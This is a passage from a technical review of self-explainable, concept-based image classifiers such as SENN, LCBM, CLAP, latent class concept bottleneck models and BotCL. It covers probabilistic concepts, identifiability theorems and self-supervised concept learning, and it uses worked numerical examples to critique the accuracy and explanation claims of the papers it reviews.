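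The experiments cannot show whether the Gaussian concepts help, because the baseline and the full method both contain the VAE, and neither comparison includes SENN with its original autoencoder.

Sarkar and colleagues also do not describe using the variance in their explanations. They illustrate a concept with the training images that represent it most strongly, and they show which images lie closest together in concept space. A user learns that a concept contributed to the score but not how certain that contribution is.

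### What the variance could tell a user

With fixed weights, the variance of a class score is easy to work out. Let the score be S = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, where b is the bias and the concepts hᵢ are independent with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ². The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. A weight multiplies a concept's variance by its own square, and the variances of independent variables add, so

E[S] = b + Σ wᵢμᵢ and Var(S) = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²

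In the zebra classifier, suppose the earlier concept scores are now means and each concept has a standard deviation as well.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Zebra weight | Contribution to mean | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Hooves | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Bias | | | | −0.50 | 0.00 |
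| **Zebra score** | | | | **1.45** | **0.38** |

The zebra score is 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.62, and stripes account for 95% of the variance. A user who doubts the prediction would know to check the stripes first.

Applying the formula to the zebra score minus the horse score gives the probability that the horse score is higher. This difference has weights of 3.5 for stripes, −1.5 for water and 0 for hooves. Its mean is 2.35, its variance is 12.25 × 0.09 + 2.25 × 0.01 = 1.125, and its standard deviation is 1.06, so the horse score is higher in about 1.3% of draws. Treating the two scores as independent would give 0.1%, because it ignores that a low stripes score both lowers the zebra score and raises the horse score.

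The same formulas work for SENN if its network computes the weights from the image alone, since the weights are then constants for that image. Sarkar and colleagues could have attached a range to every contribution with almost no extra computation. The ranges would be trustworthy only if σ reflected real errors and the concepts were independent. When two concepts vary together, the variance of the score gains the term 2wᵢwⱼCov(hᵢ, hⱼ). A correlation of 0.5 between stripes and hooves would raise the variance of the zebra score from 0.38 to 0.44.

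### Early uses of distributions and priors

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) shows how the choice of prior affects a linear classifier. The model compares a sample z from the VAE with prototypes that each belong to a class, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. The standard prior pulls the codes of all classes towards the same centre, which makes them hard for a linear layer to separate. ProtoVAE therefore gives each prototype its own Gaussian prior, centred on that prototype, and pulls each image's code only towards the prototypes of its class. A further penalty keeps the prototypes of a class different from one another.

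The decoder can turn any prototype into a picture, so users don't have to guess what it represents from similar training images. On CIFAR-10, ProtoVAE reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary network with the same small encoder and 76.3% for SENN. But its prototypes stand for whole classes, with ten per class on CIFAR-10, so an explanation shows which kind of cat an image resembles, not which features make it a cat.

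Probabilistic concept bottleneck models, from 2023, represent each labelled concept as a distribution over embeddings, which are vectors that describe the concept, and carry the uncertainty through to the class prediction. According to the summary in *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), concept uncertainty on CUB and AwA2 rose when something obscured the relevant part of the image, was associated with lower accuracy, and helped in choosing which concepts to correct.

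In a later, less favourable check, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) displays random test images with the uncertainty of each concept, and Probabilistic CBM often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were unclear in the picture. The paper gives few examples and proposes a competing method, but the examples show that the variance a model assigns to a concept can differ from how doubtful a person would find it.

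*Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that includes uncertainty in its explanations. The model has one prototype per class, and each prototype is a distribution. It draws many sets of prototypes and measures the distance from the image to each prototype, which gives a range of distances for every class instead of one.

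They distinguish two reasons to doubt a prediction. If the distances for the predicted class overlap with those for another class, the image is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. If the image is far from all the prototypes, it is unlike the training data. They measure the second by the share of training images of the predicted class that lie at least as close to their prototype as this image does. A SENN with Gaussian concepts could not make this distinction from σ alone.

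### Yes-or-no concepts with embeddings

Gaussian variables suit concepts that vary by degree, but many concepts are either present or absent. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich et al., 2025) therefore uses Bernoulli variables, which equal 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. Its Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) learns concepts without concept labels.

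LCBM assumes that the concepts c produce both the image x and the class y, and that image and class are independent given the concepts. An encoder q(c|x) approximates the true posterior p(c|x,y). It uses only the image because the class is unknown at test time. Since p(c|x,y) = p(x,y,c)/p(x,y), the divergence between the two distributions is

KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c|x,y)) = log p(x,y) − E_q[log(p(x,y,c) / q(c|x))]

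The divergence cannot be negative, so rearranging gives a lower bound on the quantity that training should maximise:

log p(x,y) ≥ E_q[log(p(x,y,c) / q(c|x))]

The independence assumption allows p(x,y,c) to be written as p(x|c)p(y|c)p(c), and the bound becomes

E_q[log p(x|c)] + E_q[log p(y|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

The three terms reward accurate reconstruction of the image, correct classification, and closeness to the prior. De Santis and colleagues call these goals representativity, completeness and alignment, where alignment means agreement with human concepts. The name "alignment" is too strong, because the prior specifies how often a concept should be present, not whether a person would recognise it.

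A single yes or no carries little information, so LCBM gives every concept an embedding of 128 numbers. The computation runs as follows:

1. A pretrained backbone, which stays fixed during training, turns the image into features.
2. For each concept j, a small network turns the features into the embedding **c**ⱼ.
3. The model multiplies **c**ⱼ entry by entry with a learned prototype **t**ⱼ and adds the results. The sigmoid function converts this sum into a probability πⱼ between 0 and 1. A sum of 2.2, for example, gives 0.90.
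4. The model draws the concept score ĉⱼ, which is 1 with probability πⱼ. Training uses a smooth approximation of this draw.
5. For each class i, another network φᵢ computes a weight from the embedding, and the class score is Σ φᵢ(**c**ⱼ)ĉⱼ.

The decoder receives each embedding multiplied by its concept score, so it gets nothing from an absent concept and all 128 numbers from a present one. This helps reconstruction, and LCBM's squared error on CIFAR-10 was 0.51, compared with 0.81 for SENN. Its accuracy came close to that of an ordinary network on most datasets.

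The embeddings weaken the explanation, however. De Santis and colleagues say the embedding of "vehicle" might also encode colour and size. Suppose two photographs both contain a vehicle, and the weight for "fire engine" is high only in the first because its embedding encodes the colour red. The explanation would list "vehicle" as a reason in both cases and omit the colour. With the 15 concepts they used for CIFAR-10, the embeddings together hold up to 1,920 numbers, more than the 512 features of ResNet-18. Accuracy rose with the size of the embedding before levelling off, which suggests that the classifier uses the additional information.

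A user can switch a concept off by setting its score to 0. De Santis and colleagues switch one on by setting its score to 1 and replacing its embedding with the prototype. The weight is then φᵢ(**t**ⱼ), which is the same for every image. A table of these weights would give users one fixed rule to inspect in advance. The difference between the weights in the table and those for a particular photograph would show how much the embedding had changed the rule.

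The concepts that LCBM found on CIFAR-10 vary in usefulness. One groups horses and another groups trucks, which are already classes, while two others group things on dark backgrounds and things on light backgrounds. De Santis and colleagues call the truck concept "trucks" in their list of concepts but describe it as tyres when explaining why an image was classified as a truck. It is unclear from the top images which name is right. In one CIFAR-100 example, a concept for trucks was wrongly active for a turtle, though it counted against the class "turtle". Participants in a user study found LCBM's concepts easier to recognise than those of an earlier unsupervised model.

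### A prior for the batch instead of the image

De Santis and colleagues set the prior probability of every concept to 0.2. For a concept with probability π in a given image, the divergence from this prior is

KL = π ln(π/0.2) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/0.8)

Suppose exactly one of five images contains the concept, and an encoder classifies all five correctly with complete certainty. The image with the concept has π = 1 and a divergence of ln 5 = 1.61. The other four have π = 0 and a divergence of ln 1.25 = 0.22 each. The average is (1.61 + 4 × 0.22)/5, or about 0.50. An encoder that gave every image π = 0.2 would incur no penalty, although its outputs would be useless. The standard objective thus pushes the encoder towards giving every image the same uncertain prediction.

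LCBM averages the probabilities over the batch of images it processes together before comparing the average with the prior. In the example, the average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.2, which equals the prior, so the divergence is 0. The encoder can therefore assign every image a probability of 0 or 1, as long as the concept is present in about a fifth of them.

The difference of 0.50 is the information that the concept carries about which image it came from. The average divergence per image equals this information plus the divergence of the batch average. In this example, the information equals the entropy of a variable that is 1 a fifth of the time, −0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 = 0.50. The batch-level version removes the penalty on this information and keeps only the penalty on how often concepts occur.

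The new objective can exceed the original lower bound, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(x,y). It also does not favour confident concept predictions over uncertain ones, because five probabilities of 0.2 have the same average as one probability of 1 and four of 0. Confident predictions must instead be encouraged by reconstruction and classification, which get worse if concepts switch on at random. The prior is also the same for all concepts, so a concept that is truly present in half the images incurs a penalty of 0.22.

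### Can training recover the true concepts?

None of these objectives ensures that the network finds the concepts that produced the images. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) proves that a modified VAE can find them under certain conditions. The method is called CLAP, for concept learning and prediction.

Their theory assumes that the class label influences a set of core concepts, such as the shape of the heart in an X-ray when the label is a certain disease. These concepts produce the image together with style factors, such as the type of scanner, which do not depend on the label. Given the label, the core concepts are independent Gaussians whose means and variances may depend on the label.

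A plain VAE with a classifier on top can predict perfectly in this setting and still learn mixtures of the core concepts, the same problem that arises when an invertible matrix mixes the concepts of SENN. CLAP adds a second encoder that receives both the image and the label. Both encoders share one decoder, which forces them to use the same latent variables. A sparsity penalty removes unnecessary variables. At test time, CLAP uses only the first encoder because the label is unknown.

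The label helps because training can use it to compare how the concepts vary in different classes. Suppose stripes and hooves both have variance 1 in class A, but 4 and 9 in class B, and a model learns their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, instead. In class A these two mixtures are uncorrelated, like the originals. In class B their covariance is (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5, which violates the assumption that concepts are independent within a class, so the mixtures can be rejected during training. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would be zero and the mixtures would be indistinguishable from the true concepts in the data.

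The theorem generalises this example. It requires two labels between which the variance of every core concept changes, by a different factor for each concept. A weaker version of this condition lets different pairs of labels separate different pairs of concepts. The theorem also requires a continuous decoder that never maps two different sets of latent values to the same image, a best possible classifier simple enough for CLAP to represent, unlimited data and images without noise. Under these conditions, the learned core concepts equal the true ones except for their order and scale, and the predictions are as accurate as possible. In a supplement, Taeb and colleagues extend the result on recovering concepts to noisy images.

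Ordinary photographs are unlikely to meet these conditions. Many concepts are either present or absent, so their values are not Gaussian. Concepts also vary together within a class. For example, a close-up of a horse's head hides both its hooves and its tail. If tall grass covers the hooves, animals with different feet can produce the same picture, so the decoder is no longer one-to-one. Surroundings can also count as core concepts. Dolphins usually appear with water, so water depends on the label, and recovering it would be correct according to the theorem even though a biologist would not want it in the explanation.

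Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP mainly on artificial images of simple objects whose true factors they knew. They changed one latent variable at a time and looked at what changed in the decoded image. The variables matched factors such as size, shape and colour, whereas SENN's example images mixed several factors. CLAP's accuracy was above 99%. When the artificial dataset had only one label, CLAP recovered the concepts less well, as the theory predicts.

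On real chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP found variables that seemed to represent heart shape and lung shape, but there was no list of true concepts to check them against. The guarantee also does not cover small datasets, which Taeb and colleagues name as a subject for future work.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the Gaussian assumption and rely instead on which classes have which concepts. They first prove that if two classes differ in their concepts, a model can separate the concepts found in only one of them from all the concepts of the other. This holds even when other concepts in the dataset remain mixed.

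Recovering every class-dependent concept requires a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has it and the remaining classes together have all the other concepts. For example, suppose there are four classes, where zebras have stripes and hooves, tigers have stripes and claws, horses have hooves, and bears have claws. Comparing zebras with horses and bears isolates stripes, because horses and bears have no stripes but together have hooves and claws. Without bears, the only class with claws would also have stripes, so the condition would fail for stripes.

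Zheng and colleagues note that the condition would also fail for dog breeds that share all their features, such as barking and fur. The result still assumes unlimited data, a smooth one-to-one decoder and concepts that are independent given the class. Training must also penalise unnecessary links between classes and concepts, although the true links may be fairly dense. The theorem assumes smooth distributions, so, like CLAP's, it does not cover LCBM's yes-or-no variables. In tests on photographs of clothes, flowers, animals and people, the researchers judged by eye that some variables had clear meanings, such as the heel height of a boot, while others stayed mixed.

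*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives general tools for proving such results. It lists as an open problem what happens when no model in the assumed family matches the true distribution. This is probably the case for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AwA2, so although the theorems explain why labels and varied classes can help, they do not guarantee that any concept a network finds in those datasets is correct.

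### Concepts that depend on one another

When concepts are labelled, identifying them is largely no longer a problem, and researchers can use probability to describe how concepts occur together. A standard CBM predicts each concept separately, so if a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, the model's estimate for a black throat doesn't change, although the two usually occur together.

Stochastic CBMs, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, describe such links with a joint Gaussian over the concept scores before these become probabilities. The exact effect of a correction then has no formula, so the model has to approximate it through an optimisation for every image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, replaces the Gaussian with a set of *latent classes*. Each is a typical combination of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body", and the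 model learns them without labels. The probability of a full list of concepts c is

p(c|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ | k, x)

where πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to latent class k. Within a latent class the concepts are independent. They become dependent overall because one concept gives evidence about the latent class, and the latent class gives evidence about the other concepts.

For example, suppose two latent classes are equally likely for an image. The probability of a black crown is 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, and the probability of a black throat is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The overall probability of a black throat is initially 0.5. If the user confirms the black crown, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first class to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the probability of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This update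 is exact and takes one multiplication per latent class, followed by rescaling. In timing tests with ten latent classes, a correction took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with about a second for a Stochastic CBM.

On CUB, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the Stochastic CBM and 76.8% for a CBM with independent concepts. Part of this gain comes from CUB's species-level labels, because a few true values narrow down the species.

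The last layer is linear and receives only yes-or-no concepts, so the image has no other route to the class. Unlike LCBM, the model has one weight for each pair of class and concept. This gives an exact decomposition of the expected class score. Let pⱼ be the probability of concept j for this image and p̄ⱼ its average over the training images. Then

E[score] = b + Σ wⱼp̄ⱼ + Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p̄ⱼ)

The first two terms add up to the score of an average image, and each term in the last sum is how much one concept moves this image's score away from that average. The formula holds even though the concepts are dependent, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

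In the zebra example, treat 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 as probabilities and suppose the averages are 0.1 for stripes, 0.4 for water and 0.5 for hooves. The average image scores −0.45. Stripes add 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.60, water adds −1.0 × (−0.2) = 0.20, and hooves add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which gives the same total as before, 1.45. But water now counts for zebra, and in the original table it counted against. Both versions are correct. Water's contribution was originally measured relative to an image with no water, and is now measured relative to an average image, so a user needs to know which baseline an explanation uses. In an example from CUB, the strongest evidence for a rose-breasted grosbeak was that its belly and breast did not have a solid pattern.

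The decomposition explains the expected score, not the model's output probability. The model computes that probability by applying softmax to the scores for each possible list of concepts and averaging the results, so the two can favour different classes. Suppose the lead of zebra over horse is −2 without stripes and +10 with them, and the probability of stripes is 0.3. The expected lead is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, in favour of zebra. But the model's probability for zebra is 0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.38, so it predicts "horse". The contributions would add up exactly to the expected lead, yet favour a class the model does not predict. They also depend only on each concept's individual probability, so they do not show the links between concepts that distinguish this model from a standard CBM.

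The concept probabilities are fairly reliable. A model is well calibrated if concepts it assigns an 80% probability are present about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency.

| Calibration error of concepts | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with independent concepts | 2.42% | 5.17% | 4.16% |
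| Stochastic CBM, links computed per image | 1.79% | 2.35% | 1.67% |
| Latent Class CBM | 1.09% | 0.97% | 1.47% |

For the two CIFAR datasets, the reference labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Good calibration on these datasets therefore means agreement with CLIP, which may mislabel such small images.

The class probabilities are less well calibrated than the concept probabilities. Their calibration error was lowest with 200 latent classes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it did not fall steadily as the number of latent classes grew. On CIFAR-10, it was 10.2% with one latent class (equivalent to independent concepts), 11.4% with ten, 9.2% with 50 and 6.3% with 200. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.7% with one, 4.4% with ten, 5.4% with 50 or 100, and 3.5% with 200. Even with 200 latent classes, the class error on CIFAR-10 was more than six times the concept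 error.

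## Training experiments: discovering concepts through self-supervision

The prior in a probabilistic model controls how a concept's scores are distributed, but not what the concept represents. Self-supervision is meant to influence that too. The training program alters an image, for example by rotating it 90 degrees, and the network has to predict the alteration from its concept scores. This artificial task is called a *pretext task*. Nobody has to label the images by hand for it, because the program records what it changed.

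### What a rotation label can teach

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes these tasks with one formula. For each image x, the program picks a transformation v from a fixed list and applies it. Training then adjusts an encoder f and a predictor p to minimise the average of

−log p(v | f(v(x)))

A predictor that can only guess among angles of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss can fall below that only if the encoder keeps some evidence of the angle. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) lists lighting, shadows and the spatial arrangement of features as useful evidence. In a photograph of a zebra, the sky above the animal and the legs below it would be enough to identify the angle.

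The loss does not determine how the concepts divide up this evidence. The angle has four possible values, or two bits of information, and the loss reaches its minimum once the concept scores together are enough to determine the angle. One concept could stand for "legs point downwards", or ten concepts could each hold a meaningless fraction of the answer.

Rotation prediction also conflicts with what people expect of many concepts. A zebra keeps its stripes when the photograph is turned on its side, so the stripes score should stay the same. But if every score stayed the same, the predictor's average loss could never fall below 1.39. The formula therefore rewards at least some features that change with the angle, although *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* credits the task with producing features robust to geometric transformations.

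Ordinary test photographs are all upright, so a concept that measured only the angle would have the same score for all of them, and a layer with fixed weights would add the same amount to a given class score each time. A concept that measures the angle can therefore help to classify these photographs only through whatever else it measures.

### One group of concepts for each task

In their 2021 preprint, Sarkar and colleagues combined rotation with colour jitter, a random change to an image's colours that the network has to detect. They wanted each task to give its own set of concepts a theme. The method works as follows:

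1. The encoder produces the Gaussian concepts of the VAE version of SENN.
2. The model divides these concepts into groups, one for each pretext task and a general group that belongs to no task.
3. Each task has its own relevance branch, a part of the network that computes relevance weights for that task.
4. For each training image, the procedure draws two tasks, and the model has to solve them as well as predict the class.
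5. Training adds the losses for the tasks to those for classification, reconstruction and robustness, and minimises the sum.

Compared with the VAE and SENN alone, accuracy rose from 85.45% to 85.93% on CIFAR-10, from 52.8% to 58.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 25.89% to 25.94% on AwA2. The CIFAR-10 gain is 48 of the 10,000 test images, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. The AwA2 gain is only a few images, and both AwA2 figures are far below the roughly 80% that the 2022 version of the work reached with the same backbone.

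The gain on CIFAR-100 is far too large to be chance, but the groups may not be the cause. Rotated and recoloured images add variety to the training data, which helps most when there are few images per class, as in CIFAR-100. A baseline trained on the same altered images, but without groups or pretext tasks, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Sarkar and colleagues also report scores for the artificial tasks, but most are below 50%. Colour jitter is a yes-or-no task, so guessing should be right about half the time. The tables may therefore show class accuracy while the tasks were in use, in which case they can't be used to tell whether the groups learned their tasks. The same doubt applies to comparisons between pairs of tasks, because a pair that gives better class accuracy may just be better data augmentation, and its concepts need not have clearer themes.

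### Switching the groups off

A more direct test was to switch groups of concepts off in the trained model and measure how well the rest could classify CIFAR-10.

| Active concepts | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 85.93% |
| Colour group only | 84.75% |
| Rotation group only | 19.53% |
| "Without concepts" | 21.02% |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that colour matters more than orientation because it varies more in these images. That would explain why the colour group contributes more, but hardly why it is almost as accurate as the full model. If colour could not distinguish cats from dogs or cars from trucks, which are four of CIFAR-10's ten classes, a classifier that used only colour would misclassify half the images in those four classes, and its accuracy could not exceed 80%.

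More likely, the "colour" group carries general information about the class. The classification loss trains every group, so the group that detects colour jitter can also learn the shape of a cat's ears. Some of this information may even help with the pretext task, because a blue frog has probably been recoloured, whereas a blue car may not have been.

The pretext task itself can't account for the 84.75%, because a concept that detected only colour jitter or only rotation would have the same score for every unaltered test image. The information that separates the classes must therefore come from something else in the concept scores, or from SENN's per-image relevance weights. In either case, a user who reads "the colour concepts contributed most" would misunderstand what the classifier had used.

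The last row of the table is hard to interpret. Its accuracy is above the 10% expected from guessing, so some information about the image still reached the output. The general group may have stayed on, but Sarkar and colleagues do not say. If it stayed on in every row, adding the rotation group lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and adding the colour group raised it by almost 64.

The rotation group's low score does not prove that it contains little information about the class either. The model learned its weights with all the groups switched on, so the rotation group may only have made small corrections to the colour group's answer. A new linear layer trained on the rotation concepts alone could be much more accurate. Testing on greyscale versions of the photographs would help check whether the colour group's concepts are about colour, because its accuracy should collapse if they are.

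### How to keep the object out of the colour group

*Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) addresses almost the same problem, though not for self-explainable classifiers. When the transformations are colour and rotation, its method learns separate sets of features for colour, rotation and content, where content is everything the transformations leave unchanged.

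To train the colour features, the program makes two copies of a frog photograph with the same colour change but different rotations. The colour features of the two copies must match, so they cannot include the angle. They could still include "frog", because both copies show one. A further term therefore rewards high entropy across all three sets together, which discourages storing the frog twice. Eastwood and colleagues explain that without this term, each set could hold its own copy of the content. This seems to have happened in the 2021 preprint's colour group, where training encouraged the model to include colour information but did not discourage it from including other information.

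Eastwood and colleagues prove that their method can recover each transformed property separately. One condition is that, after the transformations, the properties are independent of the content and of one another. Real colours often don't meet this condition. For example, frogs tend to be green, and most are still greener than most cars after a mild colour change. The researchers call this kind of dependence arguably the most realistic case, and think it makes recovering the properties infeasible.

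Their results also depended heavily on the strength of the constraint. On artificial images of coloured shapes, they first tried to learn content alone. With weak transformations and the standard settings, a linear model could still use the features to predict the properties they were meant to discard, with an r² of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. When they increased the penalty until the features of matching copies were almost identical, r² fell to 0.08. *MAST* (2023) pursues the same goal with learned masks, which select a subset of the features for each transformation.

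### The 2022 version: concepts beside the classifier

The version published at CVPR 2022, *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, drops the groups, the Gaussian concepts and the relevance network. The ordinary last layer of ResNet-18 now predicts the class. A single fully connected layer computes the concept scores from the same features, and another also predicts the class, using those scores.

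The loss has three main terms: the classification error of the backbone's own prediction, the error of a decoder that reconstructs the image from the concepts, and a fidelity loss that penalises differences between the backbone's prediction and the one made from the concepts. For self-supervision, the program rotates the image by one of the four angles, and an additional classifier predicts the angle from the concept scores, a task shared by all the concepts.

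This design needs about 60% of SENN's training time and memory. But the weighted sum of concepts now produces a second answer, which training pushes towards the model's own answer, so the user again has the two models that Rudin warned about. The two answers agreed on 99.11% of test images for CIFAR-10, 97.84% for AwA2 and 90.22% for ImageNet. So for almost one in ten ImageNet test images, the explanation supports a class that the model did not predict.

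High agreement can also have a trivial cause. ResNet-18's last layer computes ten class scores for CIFAR-10 from 512 features. The concept layer also has ten outputs, so it could compute the same ten scores, and the next layer would only need to pass them on. The fidelity loss would then be zero, and every concept would be a class. The top images suggest that this partly happened, as Sarkar and colleagues observed that each CIFAR-10 concept corresponds to features of a single class, such as cats or frogs. Their ImageNet model had only 100 concepts for 1,000 classes, so it could not copy the scores. Its two predictions agreed less often, but its concepts were more general. One covered the faces of tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat.

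The number of concepts hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 91.51% with five, 91.68% with ten and 91.58% with fifteen. This is unsurprising when the prediction does not pass through the concepts. The concepts' top images did change, with five concepts missing many of the classes. A concept for deer appeared only with fifteen, but horses, trucks and cars then had two each. Removing the decoder raised accuracy slightly, but the top images for a concept then had no obvious common feature.

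The effect of rotation prediction was small. The table compares training without it and with it.

| | Backbone's prediction | Prediction from the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68% → 91.28% | 90.86% → 90.93% |
| ImageNet | 65.09% → 64.84% | 58.73% → 60.28% |
| AwA2 | 81.04% → 79.89% | 79.29% → 79.77% |
| CUB | 63.05% → 61.93% | 61.49% → 61.81% |

Sarkar and colleagues see the right-hand column as evidence that self-supervision improves the concepts, but the improvement on CIFAR-10 is seven images in 10,000. The largest gain, on ImageNet, is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the starting value as 59.73%, which would reduce the gain from 1.55 points to 0.55.

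The accuracy gap between the two predictions narrowed, but mostly because the backbone got worse. On AwA2, the gap shrank from 1.75 points to 0.12, and the backbone's decline accounted for 1.15 points of that change. Even a larger gain would not show that people could recognise the concepts more easily, and there is little reason to expect a rotation task to have that effect.

### BotCL: finding concepts in parts of the image

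Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, put the concepts back between the image and the class. Their Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL) also records where in the image it finds each concept, using a mechanism called slot attention:

1. The backbone produces a feature vector for each region of the image, and the model adds information about the region's position.
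2. Each concept has a learned prototype. The model compares the prototype with every region and gives each region an attention value between 0 and 1.
3. The concept score is the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of these values, which keeps it below 1. If the values add up to 1.5, the score is 0.91, and if they add up to 0.5, it is 0.46.
4. A linear layer with fixed weights and no bias turns the concept scores into class scores.

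A user can display the attention values as a map. In an example from CUB, separate concepts covered a bird's head, wing, back and feet. If a concept's top images were all of zebras on dry grass, the map would show whether the model was responding to the zebra or the grass, but not which property of the zebra it was responding to.

To shape the concepts, Wang and colleagues tried two forms of self-supervision. One was SENN's reconstruction of the image. The other was a contrastive loss, which makes the scores of images from the same class similar and those of images from different classes dissimilar. It first rescales each score from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. For two images with rescaled scores t̂ and t̂′, the loss is

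−log σ(t̂ᵀt̂′) for the same class, and −log(1 − σ(t̂ᵀt̂′)) for different classes

where σ is the sigmoid function. This loss uses the class labels, so it is self-supervised only in the sense that nobody has to label the concepts. It could not learn from unlabelled images.

The loss also influences which concepts the model finds. Suppose a zebra image shows stripes and hooves but no water, and a horse image shows only hooves. Their rescaled scores for stripes, water and hooves are (1, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), the product is 1, and the loss for the pair is 1.31. If the model stopped detecting hooves on horses, the product would be −1 and the loss would fall to 0.31. The contrastive loss therefore discourages concepts that different classes share, even when they are correct. It can't eliminate them when classes outnumber concepts, as on CUB, where the model had 50 concepts for 200 species.

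Two regularisers act on the image features behind each concept. *Individual consistency* rewards similar features whenever the same concept is present in different images, so that a concept does not mean a beak in one image and a branch in another. *Mutual distinctiveness* penalises similarity between the average features of different concepts, so that two concepts don't both represent beaks. A quantisation loss also pushes every concept score towards 0 or 1.

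The contrastive loss worked much better than reconstruction except on handwritten digits.

| Accuracy of BotCL | With reconstruction | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, first 200 classes | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| Artificial shapes | 78.5% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits | 98.3% | 98.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to where things appear in the image. The strokes of a 7 are always in about the same place, so a few concept scores are enough to redraw it, but a bird can be anywhere in a photograph, and knowing that it has a yellow head is not enough to redraw the picture. When they varied the weight of the contrastive loss, they found that it helped a lot on CUB and the artificial shapes but less on ImageNet, which has more training images. They suggest that self-supervision may matter most when training data are limited.

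The two regularisers hardly affected accuracy on CUB and ImageNet, and training could fail when their weights were large. They could still have affected the concepts, because many different sets of concepts can give the same accuracy. To see this effect, the researchers needed the artificial dataset, in which combinations of five known shapes determine the class and ten other shapes are distractions. With 15 concepts, BotCL found the five relevant shapes reliably, scoring 0.925 out of 1 for completeness. Its purity was only 0.744, because some concepts responded to several shapes. K-means clustering reached a purity of 0.978, but a classifier based on its clusters was only 74.7% accurate.

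In another ablation, accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues increased the quantisation loss, which suggests leakage. They explain that the scores had been encoding extra information, such as how much of the image a concept occupies. The scores can encode this because the hyperbolic tangent gives a higher score to a concept that covers more regions. An explanation such as "yellow head, 0.6" could therefore depend partly on how close the bird was to the camera.

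BotCL also needed its number of concepts set separately for each dataset. Too few lowered accuracy, and too many tended to make training fail. BotCL was about as accurate as an ordinary network on up to roughly 200 classes, but less accurate on more.

De Santis and colleagues later matched the concepts of several models to human categories and measured the agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. On CIFAR-100, BotCL scored 0.38 with reconstruction and 0.40 with the contrastive loss, a difference within the variation between training runs. SENN scored 0.44, and LCBM, which De Santis and colleagues developed, scored 0.60. The contrastive loss can therefore improve accuracy considerably without bringing the concepts closer to human ones. However, the human categories for CIFAR-100 were its 20 broad groups of classes, so a good concept for fur or wheels would have scored badly.

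### Learning from altered copies

*C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) applies contrastive losses to SENN itself, training a classifier to choose driving actions, such as "stop" or "turn left", from street photographs. One loss makes the concept scores similar for images with the same correct action. The other, called Barlow Twins, compares each photograph with an altered copy in which random noise replaces everything except the detected objects and their immediate surroundings. It trains each concept's score to be the same in both versions and uncorrelated with the other concepts' scores.

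The altered copies bias the concepts towards objects such as cars and traffic lights, because a concept that responds to the background changes its score when the background disappears. The method still relies indirectly on human labelling, since Faster R-CNN, the program that finds the objects, learned from photographs in which people had marked such objects.

C-SENN reached a mean F1 score of 0.618 on the driving actions, compared with 0.539 for an earlier SENN variant and 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model. It was trained without the dataset's 21 human concept labels, such as "green light", and the concepts it learned had little correlation with any of them. One focused on the right side of objects and another on their base. Sawada and Namamura suggest that such concepts could offer new insights. But the concepts may also be arbitrary mixtures, because C-SENN's two contrastive losses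 do not solve this problem with SENN's original loss.

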